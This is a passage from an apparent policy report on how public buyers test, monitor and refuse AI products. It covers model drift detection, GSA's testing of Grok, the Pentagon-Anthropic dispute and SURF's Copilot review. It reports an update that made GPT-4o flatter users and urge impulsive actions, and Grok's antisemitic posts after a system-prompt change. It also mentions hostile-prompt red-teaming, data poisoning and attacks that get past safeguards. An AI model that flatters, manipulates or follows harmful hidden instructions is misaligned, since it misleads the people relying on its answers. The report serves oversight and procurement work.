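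Even in GSA's own contracts, officials don't have to add the clause to existing agreements. The July version of GSA's memo on these changes, Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, leaves that decision to the contracting officer, who may add new terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration". Consideration is something of value that each side of a contract gives the other. The government may therefore have to pay, or give up something else, for a right to test that would have been a standard term in a new contract.

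An agency in FEMA's position also wouldn't get everything it wanted from the final clause, which requires the contractor to help the government run tests but not to run them itself. An agency without evaluators would need to hire some, borrow another agency's, or pay separately for vendor testing.

### Rules in the EU, the UK and Canada

Other governments divide rights and duties differently. The EU has a general AI law, the AI Act, and voluntary model clauses for public buyers. The UK government relies mainly on guidance, particularly its *AI Playbook*. Canada's federal departments must follow the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The table compares these with the American rules.

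| Rule | Can the buyer make the vendor allow a test? | Does the buyer have to test before use? |
|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21 | No | Yes, for high-impact AI |
| US: M-25-22 | Only through the contract terms it tells agencies to write | No, but OMB encourages it |
| US: M-26-04 | No | No, the buyer has to collect documents |
| US: GSA's clause | Yes, for large language models | No |
| EU: model clauses | Yes, through an audit, if the contract includes the clauses | No |
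| EU: AI Act | No | No, but many public bodies have to assess the effects on people's rights |
| UK: *AI Playbook* | No, the right has to come from the contract | No, but the government advises it |
| Canada: directive | Yes, for purposes such as audits and investigations | Yes, mainly for unfair bias |

The EU's AI Act makes the provider, usually the system's developer, responsible for most of the testing. For uses the law classes as high-risk, the provider has to test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. The organisation that deploys the system has to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it has to suspend use and tell the provider. A public body also has to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it, but it can do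 that without testing the system.

Deciding who is eligible for public benefits is a high-risk use under the Act. Using an assistant only to explain the rules probably isn't, and M-25-21 has the same gap. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as eligibility decisions until as late as December 2027.

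The EU's model clauses, last updated in March 2025, are closer to GSA's clause because they bind the supplier. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They let the buyer have the system audited and oblige the supplier to cooperate. Using them is voluntary, and by design they leave out acceptance, payment and liability, which the rest of the contract has to cover. A city that attached them to a contract without an acceptance procedure could discover a serious fault through an audit and still have no agreed way to reject the product.

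In the UK, the *AI Playbook* advises departments to test a product fully before they deploy it and to keep checking it afterwards. This is guidance, so a department doesn't break the law by skipping the test. A separate transparency standard does require central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools. The public can learn from those records that a tool exists and how a department uses it, but the records are not tests. A department gets its right to test from the contract, for example from the model schedule that lets the buyer approve test plans and send witnesses. That schedule gives it much more power to reject a product than the *AI Playbook* does, though it was written for services in general and not for language models.

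Canada comes closest to giving buyers both a right and a duty to test. Its directive covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before launch, a department has to complete an impact assessment and test for unintended bias and other unfair effects. More serious uses also need a review by outside experts. If the system contains proprietary software, the government has to keep the right to access and test it when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. The government can let outside parties do this review.

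The right is narrower than GSA's because it depends on one of those purposes, while GSA's clause lets the government test whenever it likes. The duty is also limited, because a department could test thoroughly for bias and still miss errors that affect every group equally, such as a wrong deadline for all applicants. As in the United States and the EU, a chatbot that gives general advice may fall outside the rules because no official relies on its answers to make decisions.

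### Buyers outside these rules

The OMB memos don't bind American cities, most hospitals or private companies. These buyers don't automatically get the rights in GSA's clause either, so they can test only what their contracts allow. GSA's wording is public, so they can copy it, and Zava recommends that private buyers use the clause's structure when they renew a contract. For the benefits assistant, the key terms would be a right to test the system as residents will use it, an interface for sending thousands of questions, and a promise that the vendor won't train on those questions.

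Zava also warns private buyers not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. San Antonio could not make its requirements work even with a skilled testing team. A single city may have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without the product. It would have a better chance of getting the right to test if several cities asked for the same wording, or if it bought through a shared contract that already included that right.

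## Whether a passed test still holds after the model changes

An acceptance test measures a configured system as it was when tested. If a city tests its benefits assistant in January, by June the vendor may have moved it to another model, rewritten its instructions or changed the software that runs it. The January result still holds for whatever stayed the same, but the city often doesn't know what changed.

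### What can change, and how the buyer finds out

| What changes | Example for the benefits assistant | How the city finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer retires the model, and the vendor moves to its successor | Usually from advance notice, but an update under the same name may come without any |
| Hidden instructions | The vendor tells the model to keep its answers short | Often only from the changed answers |
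| Default settings | The vendor reduces how long the model reasons before it answers | Sometimes from a message in the product |
| Filters | The vendor relaxes the program that checks replies | Only if the vendor chooses to say so or the contract requires it |
| Serving software and hardware | A fault sends some questions to the wrong servers | Usually after the vendor has found the fault |
| Connected tools and documents | Someone replaces the page on rent rules | From its own staff, if the city runs them |
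| The city's own use | Housing officers start drafting decisions with the assistant | From its own staff, if they report it |

A vendor can alter a product overnight without changing the model by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions sent to the model with each user's question. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, got a version with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

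A system can also perform worse even if the vendor changes nothing. Epic's sepsis model, for example, raised many more alerts once COVID-19 patients arrived.

### Updates and faults that made models worse

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

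OpenAI had tested the update before launch. The update did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and launched the update anyway. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

A buyer's accuracy test could easily have missed this change too. If the benefits assistant became more agreeable, it might still answer "Do I qualify for help with rent?" correctly. The risk of a wrong answer would be greater if a resident wrote, "I have a job, so I don't qualify, do I?" A city would detect the problem only if its test included questions that contain a mistaken belief.

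The three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 were in its infrastructure and did not involve a new model. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), it began on 5 August, got worse from 29 August, and affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a server misconfiguration that corrupted some output from three models and a compiler fault that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand, and that detailed user reports helped it find the faults.

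Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium so that users would wait less. It told users in the product, but reversed the change on 7 April after they complained.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made the tool forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
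- On 16 April, it added a hidden instruction to keep replies short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 percent drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April, before Anthropic published this account, that customers' anger threatened the goodwill the company had built up. Customers who connected their own software directly to the models weren't affected. A city that builds its own assistant this way avoids some of the risk from a vendor's product changes, but not the risk of faults like those of 2025, which also affected direct customers.

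These cases complicate the argument for relying on inspectors inside the developer. An inspector might learn of a change before it goes live, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's own staff had full access and still let the changes through. User complaints were important evidence at Anthropic, but a single city has far fewer users and may get only a handful of complaints, which it could mistake for ordinary errors.

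### Detecting a change from outside

Researchers have developed cheap ways to tell whether a model behind a paid interface has changed. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some interfaces return the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the probabilities. They do this ten times and compare the average probabilities with those from ten earlier replies. The probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers use a statistical test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

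Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Its AUC, the measure researchers used for Epic's sepsis model, was 0.92. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. They also monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. But only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities the method needs.

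In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They set the model's randomness to its minimum and look for inputs where the two most likely words are almost equally probable. Even a tiny change to the model can then change which word it produces. To find these inputs, they send each random text three times and keep those that get more than one answer. On most services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method was about as accurate as the best ones that use probabilities, and it cost one-thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

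Such sensitive tests may also react to harmless changes, such as new hardware. They don't show whether the answers got better or worse. They also can't identify what caused a change in an application's behaviour, a limit that *You've Changed* (2025) acknowledges in its own detection method. A detected change would give a city reason to rerun the acceptance test, but not to reject the assistant.

A reseller might also charge for an expensive model and secretly supply a cheaper one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with obscure factual questions that the genuine model answers the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong. Other models are less likely to make the same mistakes. With between 105 and 681 questions per model, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would be profitable for a reseller. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models or in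 28 later ones, but 44 checks are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent. The most expensive check cost $0.67, not counting the initial work of preparing the questions.

Fang and colleagues then checked 28 models sold by six resellers and found that seven did not match the official service. A mismatch is a strong reason to question a reseller, but it doesn't prove fraud. The method takes the official service as its standard, so it is mainly useful to buyers who get a model through someone else.

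Substitution is harder to detect when a reseller answers only some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for ordinary differences in settings, and counts the replies that are still unusually surprising. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 services that used only the advertised model at most 6.9 percent of the time. When one request in ten went to a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

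*API-TAIL* failed in one of the other cases, where the substitute was the advertised model's immediate predecessor, running on the developer's own platform. Even when a quarter of the replies came from the old model, the test detected the substitution only 7 percent of the time. The buyer also needs its own copy of the advertised model, so *API-TAIL* can't check a service that claims to supply Claude or GPT. The earlier method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) has the same limitation.

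### Notice and access under GSA's clause

GSA's contract clause for language models gives federal agencies two protections when a model changes. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor alongside the old model. This overlap must last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, Zava explains. The contractor must also report material changes within seven days of identifying them if they increase bias, weaken safeguards, or make the model's output worse or less truthful, according to Will. The report must cover the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects it found.

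Neither protection is a guarantee. A contractor can make "reasonable efforts" and still fail. If another company controls the retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. The first draft was stricter about notice. It required contractors to tell the government about material changes in advance, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

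The seven-day deadline would have helped little in the incidents of 2025. If OpenAI had been a contractor under the clause and had identified the flattery on 27 April, its report would have been due by 4 May, several days after it withdrew the update. Anthropic opened its investigation about four weeks after the first fault began, and the seven days would have started only when it identified the problem. A contractor that considers a change harmless, as OpenAI did before launching the update, has nothing to report. The right to try a successor would not have applied to Anthropic's faults either, because the company wasn't replacing a model.

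The clause is more useful for planned retirements. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Direct customers had 61 days' notice, about twice the clause's minimum for trying a major version. A contractor that took the full five business days to pass on the news would have left its customer 54 days.

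Whether that is enough time depends mostly on how many answers the customer has to mark. At two minutes an answer, one full-time employee could mark 3,000 within 30 days. The 15 days allowed for a minor version include about 80 working hours, enough to mark only 2,400. If the test reveals a fault, the city also needs time to change the assistant's instructions and test it again.

### Repeating the test

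Software engineers call repeating a test after a change a regression test. The buyer puts the same questions to the old and new versions of the model and looks for answers that got worse. The questions should stay the same because a new set might be easier or harder. The same people should mark both sets of answers without knowing which version produced them, since their standards may shift over time.

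Suppose the old version of the assistant answers 90 percent of ordinary questions correctly. The city wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a given drop, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if accuracy hasn't changed. Let *b* be the share of questions that only the old version gets right, and *c* the share that only the new version gets right. The drop in accuracy is *b* − *c*, and the number of questions needed is roughly:

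*n* ≈ 6.2 × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)²

The 6.2 comes from the two error rates the city has chosen. The table compares this approach with asking each version a different random set of questions, with *c* assumed to be 2 percent.

| Accuracy of the new version | Same questions for both versions | Different questions for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 3,100 | 12,000 each |
| 87% | 480 | 1,400 each |
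| 85% | 220 | 540 each |
| 80% | 87 | 150 each |

A city that can mark about 500 pairs of answers would therefore usually notice a drop of three percentage points. Marking 480 new answers would take 16 hours, or 32 if staff marked the old answers again at the same time.

A fault that affects only some requests is harder to notice. Suppose the misrouted requests in Anthropic's worst hour were 20 percentage points less accurate than the rest. With 16 percent of requests affected, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 3.2 points, and a test conducted a week earlier or later would have found a smaller drop.

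Detecting a change in rare errors takes much larger samples. If the city asked each version of the model different questions, it would need about 18,500 per version to detect a rise in serious errors from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and marking each set would take more than 600 hours. It would do better to keep a separate list of questions where a wrong answer would be serious, such as whether a landlord can refuse a rent voucher, and ask all of them several times after every known change to the model. This can catch the return of a fault the city already knows about.

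Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a city that tests every month has a 46 percent chance of at least one in a year. The city can check an alarm with a second set of questions before acting on it. It should also add questions over time, because residents' complaints will reveal faults that the original test didn't cover.

If a language model marks the answers, an update to that model can change the scores even when the assistant hasn't changed. The testing tools may also disappear. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on the same day that Anthropic planned to retire Sonnet 4.5. A city should keep its questions, answers and marks in its own files, along with some human-marked answers for checking a new grader.

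### Staying on a fixed version

Many developers let customers pin a model, which means choosing a dated version and continuing to use it. A city that pins its model can test the next version while residents keep using the one that passed, then switch when it is ready. Without pinning, residents may already be using the new version while the city tests it.

Pinning a model version does not guarantee that its behavior stays the same. The faults of 2025 affected Claude Sonnet 4 while its name stayed the same, and a vendor can still change the filters or hidden instructions around a pinned model. Pinning also ends when the developer retires the version. Anthropic scheduled a dated version of Sonnet 4.5 to retire 14 months after its release.

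Staying on an old version can also make a city less secure. Developers sometimes change a model because people have found new ways to get past its safeguards, as Chauvin and colleagues note. A city that keeps the old version may miss the fix, and attackers can keep using a method they know works. There is little evidence on how large this risk is. Developers may be able to block some attacks with filters, which protect customers on the old version without changing the model.

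For an assistant that only explains public rules, a few weeks' delay to finish the full test is probably worthwhile, because a successful attack would mostly produce embarrassing text. If the assistant can open residents' files, a known way around its safeguards could expose private data, and waiting a month to rule out a small drop in accuracy would not be worth that risk. In that case, the city could run its short list of serious questions on the repaired version, switch the same day if the answers are acceptable, and finish the full test afterwards. If the answers are not acceptable, it could cut off the assistant's access to the files until it has a version that is both repaired and tested.

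## Whether a buyer can refuse a model or force a change

An acceptance test protects people only if the buyer can refuse the product or get the vendor to repair it. A city that finds a serious fault in its benefits assistant may have to use it anyway, because it has closed the old phone line or because no other vendor sells anything similar. Residents will then get the same wrong answers they would have gotten without the test.

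### What gives a buyer leverage

Whether the city can refuse depends mainly on its alternatives. It can easily turn the assistant down if a rival product passes the same test, or if staff can keep answering questions by phone. Refusing gets harder once the city has connected the assistant to its records and trained its staff to use it. The cost of replacing a product already in use is called the switching cost, and a buyer with a high switching cost is locked in.

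Suppose replacing the assistant would cost the city $60,000, including a new acceptance test, and the replacement would last three years. The city would then save money by keeping the faulty assistant unless the faults cost it more than $20,000 a year. Most of the harm from wrong answers falls on residents and never appears in the city's budget, so a city that counts only its own costs will tolerate many faults.

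Whether a vendor makes a repair depends on how much the buyer is worth to it. If a repair costs $500,000 and a city pays $180,000 over three years, the vendor is better off losing the city. Three such cities acting together would be worth $540,000, enough to make the repair worthwhile. San Antonio's testing team was in the position of the single city. Publicity can help a small buyer, because a vendor that ignores a published failure may lose other customers too.

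Contracts add to this leverage by letting a buyer withhold payment, reject the product or, under GSA's new clause, suspend its use at any time. These rights help less when the buyer can't work without the product. Deadlines also weaken a buyer's bargaining position, as they did when the Federal Emergency Management Agency ordered its planning tool. The staff who run the tests also may not have the authority to decide whether to accept the product.

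### SoKAT and Maven

The Department of Veterans Affairs could retire SoKAT, its tool for spotting suicidal thoughts in survey answers, because it already had other tools for suicide prevention. It had contracted with a single vendor to develop SoKAT, so it had no second bidder to turn to. According to GAO, the department's reason for retiring the tool was value for money. The case is therefore evidence that a buyer can stop after a trial, but not that the department found the tool dangerous.

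The same department kept installing its new health record system after staff at the first site reported difficulties. That system was a far larger commitment, and hospitals can't run without a record system.

Maven, the military imagery programme, used small trial contracts, which let it give the larger purchase to a rival if a vendor did badly. But officials told GAO that the early contracts lacked clear requirements, so the programme could not hold vendors to the work it expected each week. Officials are now adding measures of model performance before they award follow-on contracts.

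A city that runs several trials pays for some work twice, which it may not be able to afford. But a city choosing among existing products can put the same 500 questions to each one. If marking takes two minutes an answer, each extra product adds about 17 hours of work.

### GSA's tests and the Grok agreement

GSA has more leverage than almost any other buyer of AI, since it negotiates for the whole federal government. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try several developers' models for free. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* draws on an interview with GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, to describe how the agency decides which models to approve. A safety team tests each "family" of models for performance and harmful output, partly by attacking the models. A safety board then considers whether the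 results meet its standards.

The team runs each model without a system prompt (its hidden instructions), then with an ordinary one, then with a "negative" one. This matters because changing a system prompt can change how a model behaves. In July 2025, a month before the interview, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". An instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims had apparently been added to its system prompt. The instruction was later removed, and xAI apologised.

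Testing with a hostile prompt can show how readily a model follows bad instructions, but not which instructions the vendor will write later. A pass is therefore better evidence about an agency's own set-up than about a chatbot that xAI runs and configures.

USAi launched without Grok. Wired, citing unnamed sources, reported that xAI had been about to get an agreement like those of its rivals, but that the plan collapsed after Grok's antisemitic posts. GSA did not confirm this. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* quotes the agency as saying that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

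The agreement came in September. A GSA official told FedScoop (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*) that the safety team had analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported problems and find their cause, and tested for systematic bias. The office of GSA's chief data officer then concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. GSA was still monitoring the model, the official said. GSA announced that agencies could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per organisation until March 2027. The official's account of the tests did not mention Grok 4 Fast, then xAI's newest model.

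More than 30 advocacy groups objected. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, one of the groups, argued in *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (Branch, 2025) that Grok broke the administration's own rule that federal AI must be truthful and neutral. He pointed out that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had agreed in Senate testimony that Grok's antisemitic answers were the kind of behaviour the rule was meant to prevent. Musk had called the model "too compliant to user prompts". Branch asked the government to suspend Grok and publish any safety tests behind the decision.

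In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported similar worries inside the government. According to Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, anonymous officials told the newspaper that GSA considered Grok too inclined to flatter users and too easy to manipulate. They also thought it more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt material in the data a model learns from. The concerns had reached GSA's head, Edward Forst. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* adds that officials raised them before the Pentagon approved Grok for classified use.

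The evidence for these events varies a good deal:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025 | Public posts, and xAI's apology |
| GSA has a test suite and a safety board | Whitman, by name |
| Grok 4 met GSA's guidelines | An unnamed GSA official |
| Agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents | GSA's announcement |
| GSA officials warned about flattery and manipulation | Anonymous officials, through the Wall Street Journal |
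| The Pentagon approved Grok for classified use | The Wall Street Journal's report |

The accounts of both the pass and the warnings therefore come from people whose names are not public. The accounts could both be true, since Grok 4 may have met guidelines that some testers thought too weak, or later tests may have found problems that the first ones missed. Outsiders can't tell without the results and the pass mark. The public record does show that Grok got its agreement some weeks after its rivals, but the reason for the delay is disputed.

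GSA's opinion also did not bind the Pentagon, which chooses its own systems. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. DefenseScoop asked how it had vetted the four companies' models beforehand. A defence official said the department would assess opportunities and risks during the prototype work, and declined to say more (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

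Testing during a prototype is a reasonable plan if the buyer is prepared to stop afterwards, as Maven was. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was doubtful, saying that proper evaluation usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had taken over these contracts and that even experimental use can expose military data. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, wanted the department to see the companies' test results and be able to run its own tests.

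### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon soon used its power as a buyer to press another of the four companies, this time to remove restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a news site that covers AI, recounts the dispute as an appeals court later described it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

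Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" to the department's systems. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, but allowed up to 180 days even though it had three other suppliers under contract.

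In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) summarises the Pentagon's central argument that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A unit that has built its work around a model doesn't want to learn mid-mission that the vendor's terms forbid the next step. On this view, the law should govern how the military uses its tools, and a company should not add limits of its own.

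Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic argued in court that the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. A buyer that disliked a vendor's terms could have just stopped buying, but the designation also restricts defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

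Neither side cited a failed test by Claude as a reason. According to Wilkins' account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, military officials had strongly preferred Claude to Grok until the dispute. The Pentagon was therefore removing a model its own users rated highly while bringing Grok, which GSA officials had reportedly warned about, into classified work.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and GSA removed the company from USAi and from its main purchasing schedule. Forst said GSA rejected "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security" and that building AI for the government requires "alignment" and "trust". Agencies that had tried Claude on USAi lost access to it there, however well it had performed. State and local bodies can also buy from the schedule, which had $52.5 billion in sales in fiscal 2025, so they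 could no longer buy Anthropic's products that way. Shared purchasing gives buyers more leverage over a vendor, but it also lets one political decision override every buyer's test results.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers. It won the first case on 27 August 2026, when a federal judge in California struck down one designation. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that the judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

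It lost the second on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority relied on a 2018 law on government supply-chain security and held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad intent, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,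 2026).

If the ruling stands, a vendor that wants to sell to the Pentagon will have to weigh any limit it puts on its product against the risk of losing other business as well. Supporters of checks before sale can take this as a warning about relying on buyers, because the customer with the most power over a frontier developer may want fewer safeguards than the developer does.

### How a Dutch review changed Microsoft 365 Copilot

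Dutch buyers used their leverage to get more protection. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, negotiates with software companies for its members. In December 2024 it published an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models and works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. SURF worked with the Dutch justice ministry's office for managing large suppliers, which acts for central government.

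The review was a data protection impact assessment, an examination of how a product could harm people through its use of their personal data. It found four high risks, along with seven groups of smaller ones:

- Microsoft did not make clear which data it collected about people's use of Copilot.
- People who asked Microsoft for their own data got incomplete and incomprehensible answers.
- Copilot could generate inaccurate or incomplete information about people, and users might not notice.
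- Microsoft kept data about the use of the product for up to 18 months.

The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that SURF advised its members not to use Copilot, but said it would withdraw the advice if Microsoft dealt with the four risks. Microsoft therefore had a specific list of problems to fix and an incentive to fix them. De Ranitz, who leads Microsoft's public-sector business in the Netherlands, wrote in *Microsoft Update* that the company finished its response before a target date of 4 April 2025 and that the changes would benefit all its commercial customers.

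SURF then had a consultancy, Privacy Company, examine the product again. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that the consultants intercepted Copilot's outgoing network traffic and found 208 types of message about how people were using it. They also asked Copilot questions about documents they had given it. One answer listed five recent scientific papers with different titles but cited the same source for all five, one of the ten articles in the test folder.

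The second assessment, in September 2025, rated two risks as medium and nine as low, with none high. Microsoft had published more about the data it collects and had explained why some fields were empty in the records people requested. It had also promised to change the screen to encourage users to check answers, but had not yet done so. SURF stopped advising against Copilot and recommended limited use, with precautions. Members had to set rules for staff, block Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, and monitor the quality of its output. SURF also asked them to pass on complaints about inaccurate personal data, and warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little (Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025)).

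The two medium risks were inaccurate personal information and the 18-month retention period. Both remained after another reassessment in May 2026, and SURF's advice did not change. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (de Ranitz, 2026), Microsoft replied that it keeps data no longer than the law allows and that users are responsible for reviewing what Copilot writes. So SURF got better documentation and clearer answers to people's requests, but Microsoft kept its 18-month limit and could not promise accurate output, which is much harder for a vendor to provide than documentation.

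During the review, Microsoft added a filter meant to stop Copilot from judging employees from their messages, and published only four sentences about its purpose. Privacy Company gave the medium ratings partly because there was too little information about the filters and no way to adjust them.

SURF succeeded even though its members depend heavily on Microsoft. Van den Beukel reports in *Kunnen universiteiten zich nog bevrijden uit de greep van big tech?* that a law professor at the University of Amsterdam has put the university's dependence on one large American technology supplier at almost 90 percent. But the paid version of Copilot is an extra. A university could refuse it with little disruption, because it would keep its email and word processor, and Microsoft would lose a new source of income. SURF made that loss larger by acting for the whole sector, alongside central government.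 European privacy law probably helped too, since an organisation that ignores a high risk to personal data may be breaking the law.

SURF has had similar results with ordinary software. Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reports that the vendor of a personnel and payroll system changed the product after SURF found 14 high privacy risks in it.

A buyer that refuses a product may not stop its staff from using AI. The University of Twente planned to begin a Copilot pilot with 250 staff in late September 2026. Its head of information security, Henk Swaters, said many employees were already using AI tools that the university did not provide, and that it was better to offer a safe one than to hold the technology back. The university has licences with several suppliers and doesn't regard Copilot as its final choice. It also has its own model, but expanding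 it to serve everyone would cost too much (Kuipers, 2026, *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*).

### Near-free prices and lock-in

Grok's 42-cent price was one of several low prices offered to federal agencies. FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their models for $1 a year, and that Google, Microsoft and Meta had made similar deals for less than a dollar. These prices strengthen the buyer in one respect, because an agency can try several models, compare them on its own work, and drop one without having wasted its budget.

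But withholding payment gives an agency no real leverage when the price is 42 cents. Its leverage comes from what it might pay later, and weakens as its staff come to depend on the product. The Grok agreement also included training, engineers to help agencies build the model into their work, and a route to paid subscriptions with more features. The help is useful, but each process an agency builds around Grok makes the model harder to drop. Unnamed sources told FedScoop that the cheap deals seemed designed to get agencies to authorise the technology sooner.

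Suppose an agency with 10,000 staff reaches the end of an introductory offer, and every vendor normally charges $20 per person per month, or $2.4 million a year. If switching would cost the agency $1.2 million and the next contract lasts two years, its current vendor could charge almost $25 and leaving would still cost the agency more than staying. The vendor could instead keep the price at $20 and leave faults unrepaired, as long as they cost the agency less than $600,000 a year.

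Branch argues that such contracts risk locking agencies into the products of a few large companies and pushing out smaller competitors, which can't afford to sell at a loss. USAi reduces the risk of lock-in by offering rival models side by side, and GSA chose to pay for it by usage instead of buying a licence for every employee. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalent of AltaVista, a search engine that lost out to Google. The platform gives less protection to an agency that has connected one company's model to its own records and software.

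Buyers do refuse high prices when they see them early enough. One proposal for targeting software in the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle priced the licence at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army rejected it and is looking for a cheaper arrangement. The Army would have had less bargaining power if a cheap trial had already put the software in every vehicle.

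OMB's purchasing memo tells agencies to include contract terms that guard against vendor lock-in, and to ask vendors for clear licensing, transparent prices, and data and models that the agency can move elsewhere. Agencies that leave out such terms may discover the problem only later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, could not share its disaster damage assessment tool's output with state and federal partners because it had not secured the rights to do so when it signed the contract.

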